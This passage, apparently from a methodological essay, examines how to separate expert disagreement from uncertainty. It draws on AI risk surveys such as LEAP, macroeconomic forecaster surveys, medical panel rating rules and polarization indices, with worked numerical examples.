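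The panelists' written explanations make it unlikely that most of them saw no increase. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. This is good evidence for the direction of the change, but "five-fold" describes the panel's medians and may not match any panelist's view. It also fits only the two later dates, since the ratio for 2030 is 12.5.

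### AI's share of the total risk

For another result, the institute divided each respondent's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the risk from all causes, then took the median. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

Under rapid progress, the median risk by 2100 was 10% from AI and 15% from any cause. Dividing these also gives 67%, but that agreement is a coincidence. If three experts put the risk from AI at 1%, 10% and 12%, and the risk from any cause at 10%, 40% and 15% respectively, the medians are again 10% and 15%, but the median share of risk from AI is only 25%.

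The shares offer some support for a large rise in AI risk. If someone's share went from 30% to 67% and their estimate of the other risks stayed the same, their estimate of the risk from AI would have risen about 4.7-fold. However, 30% and 67% are medians of two sets of answers and may come from different people. Estimates of the other risks may also have changed, as some panelists argued that AI is becoming entangled with every route to catastrophe.

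### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

Splitting disagreement by scenario also requires a sound measure of how likely people think each scenario is, which is easy to get wrong. In its first attempt, the institute asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. In November 2025 it misreported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, announcing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

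Yarrow Bouchard objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), pointing out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguished three questions that the institute had run together. The announcement described the probability that progress will be rapid. A footnote described the probability that the panel will choose "rapid". The survey itself asked for the share of panelists who will choose it.

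Suppose a respondent believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the respondent's best answer is the expected share, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If the institute scored by absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20%. If 23% were the best answer under squared error for a respondent with the same view of the panel, that respondent would believe rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The expected share equals the respondent's own probability of rapid progress if they are sure the whole panel will agree and be right.

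Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation. The question, including its scenario descriptions, was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal concluded that nobody can be sure which question people were answering.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself by arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", whereas it can count the panel's votes in 2030. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking about other experts separates a stubborn respondent's own opinion from the panel's. titotal accepted the case for questions that can be scored, but replied that one question can't separate the two. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is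 as likely as not and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal proposed asking for the respondent's own probability first, then asking about the panel. This seems clearly better, though it would make the survey longer.

Bouchard also argued that the slow scenario includes a lot of progress, such as robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and so could anchor respondents to high expectations. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already been achieved. Two people who disagree this much about what AI can do now can choose the same scenario while expecting quite different amounts of further progress.

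### Economists on growth and jobs

A related survey includes the individual answers needed to split the disagreement fully. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. They wanted to test the economist Tom Cunningham's claim that forecasters disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

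Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. For outcomes such as economic growth, they also gave the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of their forecast, once with no assumption about AI and once assuming rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each set of three quantiles. A person's overall forecast is an average of their forecasts for the different scenarios, weighted by the probability they give each one, so the researchers could work out what the person must expect if progress is not rapid. For example, someone who expects growth of 2.5% overall and 3.3% under rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 14% chance, must expect about 2.4% otherwise.

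Applying the law of total variance by scenario and by forecaster then splits the total variance into four parts. The table shows them for the economists and for two invented forecasters whom Karger and colleagues use to illustrate the method. One invented forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other gives it 10%, but their expectations within each scenario are fairly similar.

| Source of variance | Invented pair, growth in 2030 | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2050 | Labour force participation in 2050 |
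|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about AI progress | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Disagreement about its consequences | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about AI progress | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Uncertainty about its consequences | 8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |

For growth in 2030, disagreement makes up 16.4% of the total variance, and nearly all of it is about consequences. The method can also give the opposite result, as it does for the invented pair.

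The part of the variance in growth forecasts that comes from disagreement about progress equals the variance of the forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the gap between average growth in the two scenarios. Both are small here. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%, and the table implies a gap of about 1 percentage point of growth. Two economists who gave probabilities of 6.7% and 20% but agreed on everything else would therefore differ by only about 0.13 points in their growth forecasts. By comparison, the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts under rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

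The method also understates disagreement about progress, because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios. The economists disagreed most about the slow scenario; the middle half of them gave it a probability between 16.8% and 60%. When one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the method counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about consequences. A rough calculation from the published quartiles and medians suggests that separating the two scenarios would reclassify only one or two of the 16.1 percentage points, so the main finding would still hold.

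Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that people who assume rapid progress may imagine different machines, because each scenario combines mental and physical abilities. Some of what looks like disagreement about economics may therefore be disagreement about AI. Respondents' explanations suggest that this effect is limited, since those who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The final sample includes only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited, and it may miss people in the AI industry with the most extreme expectations.

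LEAP's experts answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and their quantiles show a similar pattern. Among 231 experts, the median forecast of annual growth around 2050 was 2.5% if AI progress is slow, with an interquartile range of 2% to 3.5%. If progress is rapid, the median was 5%, with an interquartile range of 3.5% to 10%. The experts still disagree when they assume the same speed of AI progress, and they disagree most when they assume that it is rapid.

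Disagreement about catastrophe, like disagreement about growth, probably comes more from what experts expect at a given speed of AI progress than from how fast they expect progress to be. This is less obvious for catastrophe, because the relative difference between scenarios is much larger. The middle half of LEAP's experts gave rapid progress a probability between 10% and 30% in February. If two experts at the ends of that range both put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% under rapid progress and 2% otherwise, their overall estimates would be 2.8% and 4.4%, a ratio of only 1.6. In the 2022 tournament, individual estimates for 2100 differed by factors of thousands or more. Confirming that the same pattern holds for catastrophe would take the individual answers from the ninth wave.

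## Macroeconomic forecasters: separating disagreement from uncertainty

An economist who forecasts inflation of 2% may be almost certain or may be guessing. Most surveys collect only a single number from each forecaster, so analysts have often used the spread of the forecasts to estimate how unsure the forecasters are. Analysts can test this method with two long-running surveys in which each forecaster also gives a probability distribution.

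The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the U.S. Survey of Professional Forecasters in late 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. The European Central Bank has run a similar survey for the euro area since 1999. Both are quarterly. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, report an average of about 40 respondents in the American survey under the Philadelphia Fed and slightly fewer than 60 in the European one.

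### Measuring one forecaster's uncertainty

Each forecaster receives a list of intervals and divides 100% among them. Suppose an economist gives a 20% chance to inflation between 1% and 2%, 60% to 2–3% and 20% to 3–4%. If every value within an interval is equally likely, this forecast has a mean of 2.5%. Its standard deviation, 0.7 percentage points, measures the economist's uncertainty.

*Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros 1992, first published in 1987) used the American survey to measure disagreement and uncertainty separately. For 80 regular respondents between 1969 and 1981, it compared the standard deviation of the single-number forecasts (disagreement) with the average standard deviation of the individual distributions (uncertainty). The table gives both in percentage points. Output is gross national product in current dollars.

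| Quarters until the end of the forecast year | Inflation: disagreement | Inflation: uncertainty | Output growth: disagreement | Output growth: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 2½ | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 3½ | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 4½ | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| All | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Disagreement was usually smaller than uncertainty, but the ratio between them varied. Disagreement about inflation was twice as large at the longest horizon as at the shortest, whereas uncertainty was only 13% larger. For output growth at the longest horizon, disagreement exceeded uncertainty.

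Disagreement and uncertainty tended to rise together. With all horizons combined, disagreement accounted for 26% of the variation in uncertainty about inflation and 49% of the variation in uncertainty about output growth. But an extra point of disagreement went with only about 0.2 extra points of uncertainty, and at the shortest horizon the correlations were slightly negative, though not statistically significant. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggested that when forecasters are very unsure, they may pay more attention to each other to avoid an eccentric error, which would bring their forecasts closer together.

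### Later tests of the substitute

Most later studies have found a weaker link between disagreement and uncertainty. Clements and colleagues review work on the American, British and euro-area surveys and conclude that most of the evidence is against using disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty. One study of the American data found a strong link, but it fitted bell curves to forecasts that used only two intervals, too few to determine a curve's width. A study of the Bank of England's survey also found a strong correlation after adding data from the global financial crisis, mostly because of a few observations from its start. Disagreement may therefore help to detect a large upheaval but not ordinary changes in uncertainty.

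Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, explain why disagreement can understate uncertainty. In their model, the uncertainty of a panel's forecasts equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect from future shocks common to all the forecasts. A jump in the oil price, for example, would throw off all the inflation forecasts. Forecasters can agree on the most likely rate of inflation while recognizing that such a shock could make them all wrong. How well disagreement works as a substitute for uncertainty depends on how far ahead they are forecasting and how stable the economy is.

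Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, tested the link between disagreement and uncertainty for each forecaster, using euro-area forecasts from 1999 to 2017. They measured disagreement by the average distance between a forecaster's single-number forecast and everyone else's, and uncertainty by the interquartile range of the forecaster's own probability distribution.

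| | Growth | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in uncertainty accounted for by disagreement | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Variation in uncertainty due to lasting differences between people | 48% | 46% | 39% |
| Variation in uncertainty due to the date of the survey | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| Variation in disagreement due to lasting differences between people | 6% | 9% | 8% |
| Variation in disagreement due to the date of the survey | 44% | 29% | 36% |

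Forecasters' uncertainty was largely a personal trait, while their disagreement depended much more on what was happening in the economy. A forecaster in the most uncertain quarter of the panel had about a 75% chance of being in that quarter again in the next survey. For the quarter with the most disagreement, the figure was between 33% and 42%, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

The figures in the first row partly reflect these lasting differences. Disagreement in a particular quarter can't explain why someone always gives wide distributions. The figures are therefore better evidence of whether unusual forecasts come from unsure people than of whether a panel's average uncertainty rises when its members disagree more. The studies of whole panels are more useful for the second question, and their results are mixed.

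Rich and Tracy also looked for the effect of economic stability that Lahiri and Sheng had predicted. They compared the calm years before 2008 with the more volatile ones after 2009 and found that disagreement accounted for no more than 0.6% of the variation in uncertainty in either period. Li and Tay (2017) similarly found that differences between forecasters' distributions were related to general economic and policy uncertainty, but that forecasters' own stated uncertainty appeared to play little role.

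The distributions are imperfect measures of uncertainty too. In early 2009, the lowest interval for euro-area growth was "−1% or less", and many forecasters put most of their probability there. They looked confident because the form had no lower intervals among which to divide that probability. Forecasters can also misjudge their own uncertainty. One American study that Clements and colleagues review found that forecasters were not sure enough at horizons of up to a year, and too sure about the following year.

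### Shannon entropy

The standard deviation measures uncertainty in the units of the forecast, such as percentage points of inflation. Shannon entropy measures it in bits and needs only the probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … )

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and an outcome with probability zero adds nothing. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair choice among four outcomes has 2. An event with a 16% chance has an entropy of 0.16 × 2.64 + 0.84 × 0.25, or about 0.63 bits.

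For economists' forecasts, entropy and the standard deviation are nearly interchangeable, although entropy is more general. Lahiri and Wang (2019), in *Estimating macroeconomic uncertainty and discord using info-metrics*, fitted smooth curves to 23,867 distributions from the American survey. The curves' entropy depended almost entirely on their variance, with skewness and tail thickness contributing only about 3%.

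### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

Entropy can also measure disagreement. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

entropy of the average forecast − average entropy of the individual forecasts

The first term is the uncertainty of someone who gives every expert equal weight. The second is the average uncertainty that the experts express. The difference is due to disagreement and is zero only if everyone gives the same forecast. The law of total variance divides variance in the same way.

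The table applies the formula to three imaginary panels that forecast a yes-or-no event. The average forecast in each panel is 16%, close to the average probability that AI researchers gave in 2023 for extinction or disempowerment.

| Panel | Entropy of the average forecast | Average individual entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers 16% | 0.634 bits | 0.634 bits | 0 bits |
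| Half answer 1% and half answer 31% | 0.634 bits | 0.487 bits | 0.147 bits |
| 16% are certain of yes and 84% are certain of no | 0.634 bits | 0 bits | 0.634 bits |

In the first panel, all the uncertainty lies within the individual forecasts. In the middle panel, most of it does, and the rest comes from disagreement between forecasters. In the last panel, every forecaster is certain, so all the uncertainty comes from disagreement.

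If you pick a panelist at random and then draw an outcome from that person's forecast, the divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that you gain about the outcome by learning who the panelist was. You gain none in the first panel, while in the last you learn exactly what the outcome is.

The divergence is also an average of individual contributions, so an analyst can see who is responsible for it. If the panel's average is m, a panelist who answers p contributes

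p log₂(p/m) + (1−p) log₂((1−p)/(1−m))

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that person's forecast from the average. In the middle panel, the people at 1% contribute 0.195 bits each and the people at 31% contribute 0.100, although both are 15 points from the average. A move from 16% to 1% is a bigger change in the odds than a move from 16% to 31%. Partly for this reason, disagreement makes up 23% of this panel's entropy but only 17% of its variance.

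### Entropy in panels of economists

Shoja and Soofi (2017), in *Uncertainty, information, and disagreement of economic forecasters*, used the Jensen–Shannon divergence as their main measure of disagreement in the American inflation forecasts. They had to deal with intervals whose width changed from 1 percentage point to 2 points from 1981 to 1991, back to 1 point until 2013, and to half a point from 2014.

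These changes can alter the entropy even if no forecaster changes their mind. Suppose a forecaster thinks inflation is equally likely to be anywhere between 2% and 4%. That belief covers two one-point intervals, for an entropy of 1 bit, or four half-point intervals, for 2 bits. It could also fit into a single two-point interval, for 0 bits. Shoja and Soofi corrected some of this distortion by dividing the entropy by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of intervals. But Lahiri and Wang found that this correction fails after 2013, when the intervals became half as wide but there were still about ten of them. The adjusted entropy of the forecaster in this example would have doubled.

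Lahiri and Wang largely avoided this problem by using their smooth curves and making a further adjustment for the years with two-point intervals. In some quarters, differences between the forecasters' means made up more than 80% of the variance of the averaged forecast, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence never made up more than 50% of its entropy. They conclude that disagreement matters less when entropy is used instead of variance.

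This comparison is weaker than it looks because the entropy of a smooth curve depends on the units. Suppose the averaged forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the divergence is 0.7 bits. If inflation is measured in percentage points, the curve's entropy is 2.05 bits, so disagreement appears to make up 34% of the total. If inflation is measured in tenths of a point, the entropy is 5.37 bits and the share falls to 13%, though the forecasts and the divergence are the same. Disagreement's share of the variance doesn't depend on the units, and neither does its share of the entropy for a yes-or-no event, which has no units.

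### Distance between forecasts

Entropy also ignores the order of the possible answers. Suppose an analyst sorts a panel's estimates of a risk into ten-point intervals and calculates the entropy of the resulting shares. The entropy is 1 bit whether the panel is split evenly between the 10–20% and 20–30% intervals or between the lowest and highest intervals.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same limitation when forecasts don't overlap. *Measuring Disagreement in Probabilistic and Density Forecasts* (Cumings-Menon, Shin and Sill, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who each spread their probability evenly over a range one point wide. The table compares the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one forecast into the other.

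| Gap between the two ranges' starting points | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.5 bits | 0.5 points |
| 1 point | 1 bit | 1 point |
| 5 points | 1 bit | 5 points |

The divergence reaches its maximum once the ranges stop overlapping, because you can then tell from an outcome whose forecast it came from. The Wasserstein distance keeps growing as the ranges move farther apart.

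Rich and Tracy used this distance to compare whole distributions instead of single numbers. The measure accounted for 5% to 10% of the variation in individual uncertainty, which is still modest but much more than the single-number measure did. It was most useful when the single-number forecasts were close together. Forecasters who give almost the same number can still disagree about the risks on either side of it, and in these cases differences between the single numbers accounted for only 4% to 20% of the variation in the distance between distributions.

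Cumings-Menon and colleagues used a squared version of the distance. When the forecasts are bell curves, this measure equals the variance of the forecasters' means plus the variance of their standard deviations. If two economists both expect inflation of 2%, but one has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the other 1.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25, so they disagree only about how uncertain to be.

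The euro-area survey showed a similar pattern between 2001 and 2019. Forecasters' means for inflation were closer together for five years ahead than for five or six quarters ahead, perhaps because the European Central Bank aimed to keep inflation just below 2% in the medium term. But their standard deviations differed more at the longer horizon. Cumings-Menon and colleagues interpret this as disagreement about how likely the bank was to meet its aim, which single-number forecasts would not have revealed.

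The Wasserstein distance doesn't help with very small probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, it is the difference between the two probabilities, so forecasts of 0.0001% and 1% are about one percentage point apart, although one is ten thousand times the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence for a panel split equally between them is only about 0.005 bits, less than the 0.007 bits for a panel split equally between 45% and 55%. It is small because the event hardly ever happens under either forecast, so one outcome would provide little evidence of which forecast it was drawn from. Logarithmic spread is the better measure for a decision that depends on the ratio between the probabilities.

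### Surveys that collect one number per person

Most AI risk surveys ask each person for one number. For a yes-or-no event, that number is the person's probability, which gives their full distribution, so an analyst can split the entropy, as well as the variance, into disagreement and uncertainty.

For example, the single-peaked beta curve that roughly fits the 2023 survey of AI researchers has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.26 bits, about 41% of the entropy of the average forecast. The alternative curve, with a camp of sceptics and a smaller worried camp, has a divergence of 0.24 bits. The researchers' actual answers would give a somewhat different figure. The divergence can measure how much the researchers disagree, but the results for the two curves are too similar for it to show whether the researchers form camps.

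A single number for a date or a growth rate doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Someone who expects AI to match human workers in 2045 may mean give or take three years, or give or take fifty. The results from economics suggest that the spread of dates across experts would be a poor substitute for this information. A reasonable estimate of the width and lopsidedness of each person's distribution requires at least three points from it. The 2023 survey met this standard for its timing questions, as did Karger and colleagues in their survey on economic growth.

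Changes over time are easier to interpret when the same people answer repeatedly. If people who forecast AI resemble economists, some are persistently more certain than others, so a new sample could look more confident just because different people responded. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can reduce this problem by following individuals, provided that those who leave are not unusually sure or unsure.

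Even a complete distribution doesn't show how firmly someone holds it. A researcher who has studied extinction risk for years and one who has just guessed can both answer 5%, and both forecasts have an entropy of 0.29 bits. Asking each how far their answer might move after another month of study would help tell them apart.

A distribution also doesn't show the reasons for a forecast. Morley, Tian and Wang (2026) studied disagreement among economists about which type of shock is driving the economy. They found that this disagreement provides information that numerical disagreement and the overall level of uncertainty do not. Forecasters who disagreed with the consensus about the main type of shock also made worse estimates of current inflation. An AI survey could ask which route to catastrophe each respondent considers most likely.

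## Ordered ratings: medical panels and fifteen test histograms

Forecasts of inflation are in percentage points, but many questions put to experts allow only ordered answers, such as a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may be longer or shorter than the step from "neutral" to "agree", but the standard deviation treats them as equal. Researchers in medicine, political science and economics have devised other measures for such answers, but these measures can rank the same panels in opposite orders.

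### The RAND/UCLA rule

Clinical trials often leave it unclear which patients should receive a treatment. In the 1980s, the research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a way to ask clinicians. A panel of about nine reads a review of the evidence and rates the treatment for each type of patient from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks), ignoring cost. The panellists first rate alone, then meet, see how the others rated, and rate again. The moderator does not try to bring them to a consensus.

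The treatment is "appropriate" for a type of patient if the median rating is 7 to 9, "inappropriate" if it is 1 to 3, and "uncertain" if it is 4 to 6. It is also "uncertain" if the panel disagrees, whatever the median. Under the classic rule, a panel of nine disagrees if at least three members rate the treatment 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

The classic rule is awkward for panels of other sizes, because a third of ten people is not a whole number. Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid therefore devised a rule for panels of any size. It uses the interpercentile range, which here means the distance between the 30% and 70% quantiles. A panel disagrees if

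interpercentile range > 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from 5 to the centre of that range)

The right-hand side is called the interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry, although it is a threshold. It is lowest when the ratings are balanced around 5, the middle of the scale. When the ratings lean clearly toward one end, they can be more spread out before the panel counts as disagreeing.

Suppose nine clinicians rate an operation 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7.

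- Interpolating between neighbouring ratings, the 30% quantile is 4.2 and the 70% quantile is 7.6, so the range is 3.4.
- The centre of the range is 5.9, which is 0.9 from the middle of the scale.
- The threshold is 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.9 = 3.7.

The range is below the threshold, so there is no disagreement and the operation is appropriate. Under the classic rule, the same panel disagrees, because three members gave 1 to 3 and five gave 7 to 9, so the operation is uncertain. One person's rating can also change the result under the new rule. If the clinician who gave 6 had given 5, the range would be 3.8 and the threshold 3.4, and the panel would disagree. A published example of the method, *Appendix 2*, is also close to the threshold. Its 28 ratings have a median of 2, but they count as disagreement because their interpercentile range is 4.0 and the threshold is 3.85.

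Such conflicts between the two rules are rare. In the first tests, on 5,566 types of patient from six sets of data, the new rule missed 21 cases of classic disagreement and added 75 that the classic rule did not count. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developers chose the constants 2.35 and 1.5 to reproduce the classic rule's results. But some of the added cases look like improvements. In one panel of twelve, six members gave ratings of 1 to 3 and six gave 6 to 8. The classic rule did not count this as disagreement because four of the higher raters gave a 6 instead of a 7.

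### Simpler rules for consensus

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Many Delphi studies use simpler rules for consensus. One kind requires a fixed share of the panel, such as 75%, to choose ratings in the same third of the scale. Another uses the mean and standard deviation. In *Modified RAND-UCLA classification criteria*, a panel reaches consensus if the mean minus one standard deviation is above 7, or the mean plus one standard deviation is below 3.

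The table applies these rules to the panel above and to four other imaginary panels of nine.

| Ratings | Disagreement (classic rule) | Disagreement (new rule) | Consensus (75% in one third) | Consensus (mean and standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | yes | no | no | no |
| Four 2s, one 5, four 8s | yes | yes | no | no |
| One of each from 1 to 9 | yes | yes | no | no |
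| One 1, eight 8s | no | no | yes | no |
| Nine 5s | no | no | yes | no |

The lone dissenter in the fourth panel prevents consensus under the last rule. The mean is 7.2, but the single rating of 1 raises the standard deviation to 2.2. The RAND/UCLA rules ignore this dissenter, which makes sense if the aim is to decide how to treat patients.

The first panel shows that experts can lack disagreement without reaching consensus. *Appendix 2* blurs this distinction by reporting "no consensus" when the range exceeds the threshold. A Delphi study that did the same could report consensus when only five of nine panel members chose the same third of the scale.

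None of these rules distinguishes two camps from an even scatter. Under the RAND/UCLA method, the second, third and fifth panels all get the verdict "uncertain", although one is split, one is scattered and one agrees completely that the balance of risk and benefit is unclear. The moderator therefore looks at the individual ratings before the meeting. If cardiologists favour a procedure and surgeons oppose it, their clinical opinions may really differ. But two groups can also form because the question is ambiguous. If "mild angina" covers two grades of the condition, some panellists may be thinking of one grade and some of the other. The panel can then rate each grade separately.

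### Van der Eijk's agreement score

The RAND/UCLA rule gives a yes or a no. Disagreement indices measure the degree of division instead, and the 2023 survey of AI researchers included a question that suits them. It asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Grace and colleagues report these shares:

| Much slower | Somewhat slower | Current speed | Somewhat faster | Much faster |
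|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 27% | 23% | 16% |

About 35% wanted slower progress and 38% or 39% wanted faster progress (the rounded shares add up to 101%). These totals make the field seem split into two camps of similar size.

Van der Eijk (2001), in *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales*, proposed a score that reflects the shape of the histogram of answers. The method cuts the histogram into horizontal layers. The first layer is as tall as the shortest bar, the next reaches the top of the second-shortest bar, and so on. The method then scores the agreement in each layer and averages the scores, weighting each layer by its share of the answers.

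| Layer | Much slower | Somewhat slower | Current speed | Somewhat faster | Much faster | Weight | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | – | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3 | – | 7 | 7 | 7 | – | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 4 | – | 4 | 4 | – | – | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 5 | – | 3 | – | – | – | 0.03 | 1 |

The agreement in a layer is

U × (1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1))

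where K is the number of possible answers and S is the number that appear in the layer. The bracket is 1 if only one answer appears and 0 if all of them do. U is 1 when the answers in the layer are next to each other, as they are in all five layers here. The weighted average is 0.30.

When a layer has a gap, U is lower. Ecker (2010), in *User-written Stata Program*, gives the formula:

U = ((K − 2) × T − (K − 1) × D) / ((K − 2) × (T + D))

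T and D count sets of three answers in which two appear in the layer and one does not. D counts the sets in which the missing answer lies between the other two, and T counts the rest. If a population is split between the two ends of a five-point scale, each of the three middle answers lies between the ends, so D is 3 and T is 0. U is then −4/3, and the agreement is −4/3 × 3/4 = −1.

The score runs from −1, for two equal camps at opposite ends, to 1, for unanimity. It is 0 when every answer is equally common. *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt* (Ruedin, 2023) converts it into a polarization score from 0 to 1 by subtracting it from 1 and dividing by 2. The AI researchers score 0.35 on this scale, where an even spread scores 0.50.

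Strong division is rare on this measure. *What polarizes citizens?* applied it to 817 political statements in a German online panel that was not a random sample. Only about 20% of the statements had an agreement score below zero, and the lowest score was −0.55.

### Tastle and Wierman's consensus measure

Entropy ignores the order of the answers, so William Tastle and Mark Wierman modified its formula to include distance. Their measure of disagreement, which they call dissention, is

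−Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |xᵢ − m|/d)

where pᵢ is the share of people who gave answer xᵢ, m is the mean answer and d is the distance from the lowest possible answer to the highest. Their consensus measure is 1 minus dissention. An answer at the mean adds nothing to dissention, and answers further away add more and more.

Numbering the answers on AI progress from 1 to 5 gives a mean of 3.15. The 30% who answered "somewhat slower" are 1.15 steps from the mean, so they contribute 0.30 × 0.49 = 0.15 to the dissention. Adding the contributions of the other four answers gives a dissention of 0.44, so the consensus is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56.

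Dissention is 0 for unanimity and 1 for two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale. The documentation of the statistical software Stan gives 0.5 for an even spread, but this is only approximate. An even spread scores 0.67 with three possible answers, 0.57 with five and about 0.44 with very many. Comparing the dissention of questions with different numbers of possible answers is therefore risky.

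Both indices can change a lot if an analyst merges answers. Combining the two "slower" answers and the two "faster" ones leaves three groups of 35%, 27% and 39%. Van der Eijk's polarization score rises from 0.35 to 0.56, and dissention from 0.44 to 0.74. Both are higher than they would be for an even spread over three answers. The original five answers have a single peak at "somewhat slower", and the shares fall steadily from there to "much faster". The dip in the middle appears only after merging, which combines two answers on each side but leaves the current speed as a single answer. The usual summary of this question, that about as many researchers want slower progress as want faster progress, is accurate but makes the field look more divided than the full answers do.

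Tastle and Wierman's measure still depends on the distances assumed between answers. Numbering the answers from 1 to 5 puts "much faster" twice as far from the current speed as "somewhat faster". If "much faster" is three times as far, and the same holds for slower progress, dissention falls from 0.44 to 0.36.

In practice, dissention is close to a version of the variance. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, calculated several indices for all of the roughly 2.3 million ways to distribute 100 people over five answers, treating mirror images as the same. They compared the indices' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs of distributions that two indices put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.92 between dissention and the variance, so dissention will add little for anyone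 who finds that the variance leaves out too much about the structure of a disagreement.

### Esteban and Ray's index

The economists Esteban and Ray developed their index in 1994 to study income. They assumed that a person feels more antagonism towards others who are far away, and that this feeling is stronger when many people share the person's own position. Their index adds up this antagonism over all pairs of groups:

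polarization = C × Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ^(1+α) × pⱼ × |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the groups' shares of the population, xᵢ and xⱼ are their positions, and C is a constant that sets the scale. The parameter α controls how much identification within groups matters. At α = 0 it doesn't matter at all, and the index is just the average distance between two randomly chosen people. Esteban and Ray showed that their axioms allow values of α up to about 1.6.

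The three panels of ten experts introduced at the start have the same mean and standard deviation, and they show the effect of α. In the table, everyone who gave the same answer forms a group, and C is 1.

| α | Split panel | Dissenter panel | Even panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. Without identification, the even panel is the most polarized of the three. At α = 0.8 it is the least polarized, because each of its ten members is in a group of one. At α = 1.6, the dissenter panel's score is almost four fifths of the split panel's, because the group of nine is so large that its distance from even one person adds a lot to the score.

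The index depends on what counts as a group. In an example from Aranda and colleagues, half of a population is at the midpoint of the scale and a quarter is at each end. If a fifth of the people in the middle move slightly to one side and a fifth move slightly to the other, the index at α = 0.8 falls by nearly a fifth. It falls because the middle group has split into three smaller ones, even though some people have moved closer to the extremes. For the same reason, offering more possible answers can make a population look less polarized.

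The next table again covers the AI researchers' views on the pace of progress. All scores use a scale on which two equal camps at opposite ends score 1.

| Index | AI researchers | Even spread over five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Eijk's polarization | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Tastle and Wierman's dissention | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1.6 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

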